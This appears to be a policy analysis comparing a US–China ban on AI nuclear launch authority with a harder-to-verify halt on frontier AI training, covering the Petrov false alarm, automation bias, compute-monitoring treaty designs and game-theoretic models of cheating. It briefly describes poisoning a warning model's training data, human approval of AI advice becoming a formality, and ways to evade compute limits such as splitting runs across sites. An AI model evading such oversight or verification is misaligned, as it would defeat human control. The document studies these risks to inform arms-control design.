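| Link | What AI could do | Launch ban | US–UK–French pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Pick out missile plumes in satellite and radar data | Allows it | Requires a person's involvement |
| Warning | Choose which signals set off an alarm | Allows it | Requires a person's involvement |
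| Assessment | Estimate whether an attack is real, how large it is and who launched it | Allows it | Requires a person's involvement |
| Options | Draft and rank responses for the leader | Allows it, if the leader has a real choice | Requires a person's involvement |
| Order | Choose a response and issue the order | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Execution | Transmit the order and fire the missiles | Probably allows it once a person has decided | Requires a person's involvement |

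The launch ban clearly forbids AI only in making the decision itself. It may not cover execution, because a machine that fires missiles on a president's order is carrying out a human decision. The Lima sentence does not plainly rule out such a machine, but the American principle of positive human action does.

Whether "human control" covers the options given to a president is doubtful for another reason. Suppose that a planning system offers the president three responses: a full nuclear strike, a limited nuclear strike, and surrender. The president chooses freely among them, but the system has omitted waiting for better information. Whoever drafts the options, whether an AI system or a human staff, can determine much of the outcome without making the decision. The difference with a human staff is that the president can ask a general why waiting isn't on the list and dismiss the general for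 a bad answer.

Keeping AI out of the early links altogether could also make an accidental war more likely. Warning systems have relied on computers for decades, and the alternative to a trained model is usually older software. RSIS counts a system as AI only if it has learned from large datasets, not if it follows rules that programmers wrote in advance. A trained model would reduce the risk of accidental war if it told a rocket plume from a reflection more reliably than the old rules did. India and the three Western governments had this benefit in mind, though none of them offered figures for it.

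RSIS doubts that anyone could easily confirm such an improvement. A model has few real examples from which to learn what a nuclear attack looks like, so it may do well in simulations and fail in operation. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the model ignores a particular threat, and the defender might discover this only in a crisis.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that an American missile had left its silo and gave the report its highest reliability rating. Over the next few minutes it reported four more launches. Relations with the United States were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

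Petrov's task was to judge the alarm and inform his superiors, and he told them it was false. He had no power to launch anything. He explained to the journalist David Hoffman in 1999 that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and flawed, and the ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

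Soviet commanders might have waited for radar confirmation whatever Petrov told them, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war. But the incident shows how little the launch ban would have covered. If Petrov had confirmed the attack and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had then ordered retaliation, humans would have controlled the decision from start to finish. The decision would have complied with the Lima sentence even though it was based on a false alarm caused by reflected sunlight.

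Petrov resisted automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight and to stop looking for evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students who monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, these students missed it more often than students who had no aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, many followed it even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

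Time pressure makes the bias harder to resist, because checking takes minutes that an officer may not have. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to respond, and they fired, killing both airmen. In a nuclear attack, detection, assessment and briefing use up much of an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight, so a leader who wants to launch before the first warheads land may have less than ten minutes to decide.

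AI could lengthen or shorten this interval. If a model assesses a launch in seconds and officers used to need five minutes, the leader could have almost five more minutes to think. RSIS instead expects that fast output will leave too little time for deliberation and diplomacy, and that operators under pressure will rely on recommendations that seem more objective than a colleague's opinion. The outcome depends largely on whether commanders give the saved time to the leader or plan for a faster response.

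### How often an alarm is right

Petrov also had good statistical grounds for distrusting a system that reported high reliability. Real attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very accurate sensor will be false. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real system.

Suppose that a warning system makes one check a day, and that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000, which is about one attack every 2,700 years. The system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack, or about once in 27 years. If *p* is the chance of an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is right is:

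*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.000000999 / (0.000000999 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

Ninety-nine alarms in a hundred would be false, even though the system is wrong on only one day in ten thousand. The counts are easier to follow over a billion days, of which 1,000 bring an attack:

| System | Attacks that set off an alarm | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, false alarm on 1 day in 10,000 | 999 | about 100,000 | 1% |
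| One sensor, false alarm on 1 day in 1,000,000 | 999 | about 1,000 | 50% |
| Two independent sensors of the first kind, both of which must react | 998 | about 10 | 99% |

Cutting false alarms a hundredfold would be a huge improvement, but an alarm would still be right only about half the time. Raising the detection rate from 99.9 to 100 per cent would barely change how often an alarm is right. Adding a second sensor helps far more, even if it is no better than the first, and Petrov had one in the ground radars.

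The last row holds only if the two sensors fail independently. A single AI model that merges the satellite and radar data into one estimate could remove the advantage of having two sensors, since a flaw in the model would affect how it interprets both. Two models trained on the same simulated attacks might also make the same mistakes. An officer who sees only a merged estimate of "97 per cent likely" cannot tell whether the two sources agree or the model has relied on one and discounted the other.

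The chance of an attack also changes, and in a severe crisis it might rise to 1 in 10,000 a day. An alarm from the first sensor would then be right about half the time instead of 1 per cent of the time. Leaders therefore have some reason to take an alarm more seriously when relations are bad. But no sensor can measure the chance of an attack, and a frightened leadership is likely to overestimate it.

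### When approval becomes a formality

Petrov overruled a crude warning system. Officers would have fewer reasons to doubt a much better one, so their approval would gradually become a formality, even though nobody had handed over launch authority. AI capability might therefore become relevant again to the argument for a training halt.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an officer working alone judges 90 per cent of exercise alarms correctly, an AI adviser judges 99 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 exercises they disagree 108 times, and the adviser is right in 99 of those cases and the officer in 9. An officer who overrules the adviser is thus wrong eleven times out of twelve, and after enough exercises a sensible officer will stop doing it. From then on, the officer signs every assessment without changing any. If human control requires more than a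 signature, the launch ban would seem to limit AI capability after all, at the point where the adviser becomes better than the person it advises.

The reasoning is otherwise sound, but it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Launching in response to a false alarm would kill millions of people and start a nuclear war. Waiting during a real attack could also be catastrophic, but a country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate afterwards. If no attack is under way in one of every twelve disagreements, a leader has ample reason not to launch, even while accepting that the adviser is usually right.

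The supposed ceiling also doesn't correspond to any level of training. It depends on how one system compares with one group of officers at one task, so it can change even if the AI doesn't. If the officer has two minutes instead of twenty, the 90 per cent will fall. A small model that only classifies infrared images might outperform any officer at that task, with a tiny fraction of the compute that goes into a frontier model. People deferred to the aid in the cockpit experiment and to the Patriot battery's software, although both were primitive by current standards.

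How much people rely on AI advice also depends on their experience with AI. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice slightly, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, but if the pattern holds for missile-warning officers, training them could reduce the bias without any change to the model.

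Finally, nobody could measure the adviser's 99 per cent figure on real attacks, because there aren't enough examples. A government can measure how well officers and the system perform together in exercises, which is a better basis for a rule.

### Standards for systems in nuclear command

The worry about empty approval supports conditions on which systems may enter nuclear command and control, and on how people work with them. An invented clause might read:

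> No AI system may contribute to an assessment of a nuclear attack unless (a) data from at least one sensor reach the duty officer without passing through the system, and (b) in unannounced exercises over the past year, duty officers rejected at least 95 per cent of the false alarms that testers had planted in the system's output. A retrained version counts as a new system.

The first condition protects the independence that made Petrov's radars useful. The second tests whether approval is still a real decision. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays to check whether screeners are still looking. Such exercises have limits, since officers who suspect a test will be more alert than usual and no exercise reproduces the fear of a real attack. The two countries would also be reluctant to show each other the results.

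Much like a training halt trigger, this clause has a measurable condition and a duty, but the duty is to remove a system from nuclear command. If a new frontier model fails, the armed forces keep it out of the warning centre, and its developer can start training a successor immediately. Even if every frontier model failed, the standard would be fully met as long as the officers kept using older software.

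Deciding where nuclear command begins is harder. In May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. An analyst could use one of those systems to summarise intelligence about a foreign missile force, and the summary could shape a president's expectations weeks before any alarm. A standard that covered only the warning centre would miss this. A wider version could require analysts to mark which passages a model generated and to keep the original reports available to the people who brief the president. Even that version would regulate how officials use a model's output, regardless of the model's size.

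The June 2026 memorandum already combines controls on use with rapid development. The White House fact sheet calls for controllable systems, "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models" and new computing facilities to run future ones. It also requires companies to get approval before modifying a system that the armed forces depend on. A military that follows this policy could keep one approved version in service for years while its developer trains several generations of stronger models.

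## Checking and ending the two kinds of agreement

A foreign government would find it very hard to learn which AI systems a rival's warning centre uses, or what they are connected to. To confirm that the United States is keeping the launch ban, a Chinese inspector would have to read the software that carries warnings and orders, learn who holds which codes, and establish that no other program in the system can issue an order. The inspector would then know how launch orders travel, and so how an attacker might stop them. No nuclear power is likely to allow that. The inspection also couldn't show that the United States would keep the ban afterwards, since engineers could install different software the next day.

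Spying is a poor substitute for inspection. Even former Soviet officials gave American interviewers contradictory accounts of whether Perimeter could launch missiles automatically. A training halt concerns chips, data centres and electricity, which are much easier to find than a line of code in a command bunker, but inspectors would need regular access to a large part of the computer industry for as long as the halt lasted.

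### The pledges not to target each other

The United States has made two earlier nuclear promises that nobody could check, one with Russia and one with China. In Moscow on 14 January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would order the "detargeting" of their strategic nuclear missiles by 30 May. *Moscow Declaration* (1994), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, said that the two countries would stop running their nuclear forces day to day as if they were adversaries.

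A long-range missile flies to coordinates stored in its guidance computer, and de-targeting removes or replaces those coordinates. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), three of the four American missile types then held no targeting information. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, needs a constant reference to keep its guidance aligned, so the Air Force targeted it at open ocean. Crews on either side could restore the old targets in "seconds to minutes".

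Neither country let the other check where its missiles were aimed. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting*, a 1994 commentary, noted that outside observers had not been allowed to confirm the new settings and that Russian military leaders were not at all concerned about the change. Three years later, an amendment by Representative Curt Weldon, in the Congressional Record (1997), would have required the president to certify whether the United States could tell by technical means where a Russian missile was aimed, and how long retargeting would take.

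The pledge was still useful because a missile launched by accident would be less likely to destroy a city if it had no target or was aimed at the ocean. The Moscow Times commentary accepted that accidental nuclear war had become less likely, and neither side had any reason to give up that benefit by cheating. The pledge gave no protection against a deliberate attack, because the attacker would load the targets first. In *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative*, Waller (1997) told a House subcommittee that the agreement's stated purpose was protection from accidental or unauthorised strikes, but that the administration had quickly presented it as something very different.

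China joined in on 27 June 1998, when Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries "will not target strategic nuclear weapons under their respective control at each other", in the words of the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). China had earlier insisted that the United States promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but Clinton made no such promise. Diamond reported in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* that Clinton said the pledge would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch, while critics called such arrangements unverifiable and largely symbolic. Clinton's claim was wrong even if both sides complied, because de-targeting changes where a missile goes but does not prevent its launch.

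The governments had not worked out much beyond that sentence. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998), reporters asked what "under their respective control" meant. Berger said it covered all missiles under American control and declined to be more specific. Ten days later, at a briefing excerpted in FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News*, the Pentagon acknowledged that the arrangement had no details yet and added that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994. The United States could therefore keep its promise to China without retargeting any missiles.

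Like these pledges, the launch ban describes an arrangement inside a command system that outsiders cannot see and that the owner can change. Giving an AI system launch authority would probably take longer than loading coordinates, because engineers would have to connect and test it. But if the system already advised the officers, a government might need little more than a new procedure.

### What inspectors can tell apart, and what they would learn

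Arms control agreements differ in how much inspection they need and how much the parties can tolerate. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace part of this difference to the technology. An agreement has to give each side enough information to detect cheating without exposing other military weaknesses. How hard that is depends on the technology's distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and its integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. When military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and when the technology is widely used, close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

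| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states limit inspections, but need them less |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections are necessary, and states can tolerate them | Drones, cyber weapons, space weapons: a "dead zone" |

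Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies and found that states had failed to reach arms control agreements on almost every technology in the dead zone. They set aside other causes, such as domestic politics and the balance of power, and do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

Inspecting the launch ban would be close to impossible. An inspector would have to distinguish an AI system that advises from one that decides, and the two might run identical software. Inspection would put few secrets at risk, but they include how a country would retaliate after an attack. The tension between detection and disclosure explains this case well, but the two properties that Vaynman and Volpe use to measure it do not. Nuclear command systems have no real civilian counterpart and a very narrow purpose, so by those properties they seem to belong with long-range missiles among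 the easiest cases.

Frontier model training seems to be a clear case of the dead zone. From outside, a data centre that trains a model to plan air strikes looks like one that trains a model to answer customers, and banks, hospitals and armies all use the resulting models. A halt that applies regardless of a model's purpose avoids part of the problem, because inspectors only have to distinguish large training runs from other work on the same chips, chiefly inference, which means running finished models for users. Inspections would still risk disclosing sensitive information, because the same buildings hold companies' unreleased models, their customers' data and sometimes military work.

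### One design for a halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and think AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, sit on its executive council and bring in other countries over time.

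The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The largest runs today use more than a hundred times the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and would also have been banned. People could keep using existing models.

Under this design, the halt begins when the treaty does, whereas a trigger would wait for a model to reach a certain capability. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and that governments have to halt training before one exists, because afterwards they would also have to police its use. They call their numbers guesses. Negotiators who preferred a trigger would need nearly the same inspection system in place before anyone met the condition, because a duty to halt within ten days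 means little if nobody has located the chips.

Finding the chips therefore comes first. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 16 would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10^22. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, power consumption and informants to look for existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory.

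*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that once inspectors know where the chips are, they could count them, install cameras and require each data centre to record how its chips' time is used. Suppose a centre has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its owner can prove that 7 million went on inference. The remaining 200,000 chip-hours are enough for about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training, so this centre could not have broken the limit by itself that month. Four such centres could have broken it together, because developers can spread one training run over several sites.

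Inspectors could check the accounts by rerunning a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both governments trust, if they can build one. They could also restrict the cables between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers take up very little. A group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside could therefore serve users but would be of little use in a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this feasible with small changes to existing equipment, but they expect that checking a training limit against a determined state would be difficult overall. Most of the other methods need years of development. Until better tools exist, inspectors would have to rely on physical access instead, which again risks exposing secrets.

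Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI and giving up the American lead, and that it would impose costs on industry and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They see no political will for it now and propose to build up to it in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency.

### Research that leaves few traces

AI models would keep getting more capable under a limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

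This is the hardest part of the design to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports a finding by Scher's colleague Peter Barnett that researchers had developed around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Eight is half the number that the draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But researchers need larger experiments to learn which ideas still work at scale, and those are easier to detect.

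Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance. Some are meant to detect secret projects, through rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and sting operations. The rewards could be modelled on the American securities regulator's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Others apply to companies known to have the necessary skills. Inspectors could work permanently inside these companies, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978, or an AI system could read all their code and report only suspected violations. Testers could also examine new models for improvements that the declared training does not explain.

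Fairly few people would need to be monitored. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands can advance the frontier, and guesses that criminal penalties would reduce their prohibited work to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. AI could undo this advantage, because companies are automating their own research, and an AI system that does research is easy to copy and much harder to find than a human researcher. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems would at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

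### Why a halt gets harder to keep

Even if all this works well enough for both countries to stop training, Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the agreement would become harder to sustain, because the number of chips keeps growing while the models stay the same. A government that starts cheating in the second year has more compute than it would have had in the first and the same gap in capability to close, so its rival has less time to respond.

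Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* each month:

follower's speed = *a* + *δG*

If the leader stops and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after *T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months. This is longer than the original six months because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. In the full model, *a* rises as compute grows and as the follower's own models improve. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Under these assumptions, a follower that cheats at the start of a joint pause needs 12 months to catch up, and one that waits two years before cheating needs less than six months.

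The rest of the argument concerns what monitoring is worth. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time. A country that catches the cheat in time resumes its own programme, which returns both to the race. Let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, in expected discoveries per month of cheating, and *w* the months available to respond. The chance that a cheat escapes discovery for that long is *e*^(−*mw*), so cheating does not pay if

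(1 − *e*^(−*mw*)) × 1.0 + *e*^(−*mw*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which means that *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Since a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country will pay for an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
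| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The two limits meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time is 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost prevents an agreement from starting. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

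Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The direction of the change is more credible because it requires only frozen models and growing compute, though a treaty that also limited the number of chips would slow it. Some of the assumptions favour the agreement. At the start, monitoring would catch a cheat in time in only 32 per cent of cases. That is enough to deter cheating in the model, but a cautious government might not accept a two-in-three chance of being overtaken if its rival cheated anyway. Gan also leaves out the security risk of letting inspectors in, which is central for Vaynman and Volpe and would reduce what each country is willing to pay. Another assumption works against the agreement. Gan treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, although in the same simulation a leader that resumes on schedule still reaches the most advanced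 level first.

The launch ban does not weaken in this way. A government could reverse it about as quickly in its twentieth year as in its first, and having more chips would not speed up the reversal.

### When a halt should end

The launch ban can also last indefinitely, because leaders give up little by keeping a decision they want to make themselves. With each year of a halt, countries give up more of the medicines, products and research that stronger models might have provided. Before signing, governments will want to know what would allow training to resume.

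Past treaties offer little guidance on when to end an agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined major agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Their clauses on ending mostly cover a state that wants to leave early. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic weapons, had an extendable 15-year term and let either side withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date but included a similar withdrawal clause, and the United States left it in 2002.

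Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning whether a condition reflects the real level of risk even when companies try to satisfy it without reducing that risk. Sovereignty, or how much freedom states keep to change their minds, comes next, followed by verifiability and precedent.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
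|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties agree on later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

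Only progress in safety scores high on accuracy, but nobody has yet defined how much progress is enough. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a research field with a years-long record of solving such problems and an expert consensus that its methods work, a standard that could take decades to meet. A lack of incidents is easier to establish, but it mainly shows that the permitted models are safe, not that the stronger models that follow would be.

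Finke recommends that the parties postpone the choice. The halt would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties had not agreed on conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier if extraordinary events occurred, but it would have to give four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members would have time to react if a country outside the treaty began to build one.

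This plan gives considerable power to any member that wants to resume training, because that member can reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. The dates also fit badly with Gan's example, in which the countries stop being willing to pay for monitoring before the end of the second year. During the third year, the follower's catch-up time falls below four months. A follower that gave notice and secretly started training on the same day could then catch up before the notice period ended.

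Finke notes that a limit on a specific dangerous capability might avoid the problem of when to stop, since it could remain in force permanently while other development continued. But such a limit would need a test that developers cannot cheat, and no such test exists yet.

Neither government has asked for inspectors to check the launch ban, because neither has much to gain by breaking it. The ban has therefore given the two countries no register of chips, no practice in auditing each other's data centres and no procedure for deciding when an obligation should end. The de-targeting pledges produced nothing similar either. The inspectors who visited American and Russian missile bases in the 1990s worked under START, which limited weapons they could count.

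## What an easy agreement shows about a harder one

As far as outsiders can tell, neither the United States nor China has given an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons, so both appear to have kept the launch ban. How strongly this suggests that they could keep other agreements about AI, such as a training halt, depends on how likely they were to give an AI that authority without the ban.

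### Why good compliance can mislead

By the early 1990s, several lawyers and political scientists had concluded that states keep most of their treaties even though they rarely face punishment for breaking them. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, leading members of this "managerial school", attributed most violations to vague wording, limited administrative capacity, and social or economic changes beyond governments' control. They preferred consultation, technical help and openness over sanctions, which are expensive and can start a cycle of retaliation.

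Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but thought the managerial school had drawn the wrong lesson from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

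States choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect to break. A fair comparison therefore has to account for how much each treaty demands. Downs and colleagues call this the treaty's depth, and measure it by how far states must depart from what they would have done without the treaty. A shallow agreement asks for little change, so a state gains little by breaking it and the agreement needs hardly any enforcement.

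Deeper agreements are harder to keep because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In the paper's main example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts them by 5 per cent will hold if each country knows that cheating would bring two periods of retaliation. Larger cuts need longer retaliation, and a cut of more than about 37 per cent will not hold even if retaliation would last forever.

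Some Cold War arms control treaties had little depth. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it allowed the Soviet Union to finish the ones under construction. SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its parties broke it repeatedly. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers that were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced.

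The managerial school's best reply is that enforcement matters only where a state would gain by cheating while others comply, and that such situations are less common than its critics suppose. Downs and colleagues admit that their argument "fizzles" if this is true, and that nobody can settle the question by measuring what states want. START is also a difficult case for them, because it cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent and had no provisions for punishment. They hesitate to call it deep cooperation, since the Soviet system that would otherwise have built the weapons no longer existed. They also concede that deep cooperation can last without much enforcement if changing circumstances give states less reason to cheat. In their view, changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, but policymakers know little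 about how to produce such changes on purpose.

The launch ban looks like a promise chosen because it was easy to keep. China turned down the broad promise in Seoul, then two months later accepted a single sentence about the decision to use nuclear weapons. If both countries keep that promise, that will be little evidence that they would keep a promise to stop training. Even a deep halt could still last if the two governments came to have less reason to train.

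### Payoffs for launching and for training

A simple game can make the difference precise. Its payoffs are invented for illustration, and higher payoffs are better for the state. Suppose first that a state gets −10 if it gives launch authority to an AI system and 0 if it refrains.

| The state's choice | Payoff if the rival refrains | Payoff if the rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain from delegating launch | 0 | 0 |
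| Delegate launch to an AI system | −10 | −10 |

In reality, a rival's automated arsenal would endanger both countries, but this would lower both numbers in the right-hand column equally and so would not affect the choice. The state does better by refraining whatever its rival does, so it would refrain without an agreement and continue to refrain even if it caught the rival cheating. The ban is therefore self-enforcing and works without inspectors.

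Training is different if each government wants a lead. The next table shows a state's payoffs from training if it fears the system it would build and if it does not.

| The state's choice | Payoff if the rival halts | Payoff if the rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 3 | 0 |
| Train, without fear of its own system | 4 | 1 |
| Train, fearing its own system | 2 | 1 |

A state without this fear does better by training whether its rival halts (4 rather than 3) or trains (1 rather than 0). If its rival reasons the same way, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both train and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both halted.

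Retaliation can sometimes solve such a dilemma. Suppose the payoffs recur every year and a halt collapses once one country catches the other cheating. The cheat gets 4 instead of 3 in the first year, but 1 instead of 3 in every later year, which should deter it. But the threat works less well for AI than for trade. A country that raises its own tariffs can take away much of what the cheat gained, whereas a country that resumes training cannot take away the model the cheat has already built. If the head start makes the later race worth 3 a year or more to the cheat, retaliation no longer deters it.

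Now suppose that both governments fear their own systems, so that training while the rival halts is worth only 2. Halting is then better if the rival halts, by 3 to 2, but training is still better if the rival trains, by 1 to 0. Mutual halting is now stable, because neither government wants to leave it while it expects the other to stay. Mutual training is also stable, so the outcome depends on trust. If *q* is the probability that the rival will halt, halting is worth 3*q* and training is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so halting is better when *q* is above one half. If being the only country to halt were worth −2 instead of 0, *q* would have to be above three quarters.

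Both governments have to fear their own systems. If only the American government does, China will train regardless of what the United States does. The United States can foresee this and will train as well, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0. Each government also has to know that the other is afraid. This is hard to establish because a government that wants its rival to stop has a strong reason to exaggerate the danger.

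In this version, fear lowers the payoff for training alone but not the payoff for training alongside a rival. That makes sense if a system that escapes control anywhere would threaten everyone, because a second dangerous project then adds less risk than the first. If a state's own training added the same danger in both cases, fear would reduce the two payoffs to 2 and −1. Halting would then be better whatever the rival did, and a training halt would be self-enforcing, like the launch ban.

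An agreement to halt training therefore depends on whether each government fears its own training, and joining the launch ban is almost no evidence that it does. A government can oppose letting AI order a nuclear launch and still want the best models in the world. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government with this fear has a 99 per cent chance of joining the ban and a government without it has a 95 per cent chance. An observer who had thought it 20 per cent likely that a government had the fear should raise that estimate to only about 21 per cent when the government joins.

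Leaders' statements about AI itself are better evidence, and so far they mostly point the other way. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins with AI wins", which describes a world in which the lone trainer gets 4. Chinese leaders may have more reason for caution because they also see AI as a possible threat to the ruling party's security, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). However, they could deal with that threat by controlling how people use AI, and Lonergan also notes that China's latest five-year plan gives AI a central place in the effort to lead in science and technology.

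The clearest signs of fear come from companies. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they would slow their own development, according to ABC News. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, so he was worried both about what his company was building and about stopping alone. Governments would have to share his worry about the technology, and overcome the worry about stopping alone, before a halt could work as it does in the example.

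### Whether the launch ban was cheap

The game assumes that the two countries gave up nothing by agreeing to the ban. Jake Sullivan, who helped negotiate it for Biden, said much the same to reporters in Lima that day. He did not believe that anyone was "imminently going to hand over the control of nuclear weapons", and was more concerned that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in these areas (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The United States had also adopted a similar rule for itself before the meeting (Nover, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, 2024), so it had nothing to change.

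MacCarthy and Schonander argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. Each thought it wise, for its own reasons, to keep humans in charge, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, similarly describes an AI that launches weapons on its own as something governments have found "relatively easy to disavow".

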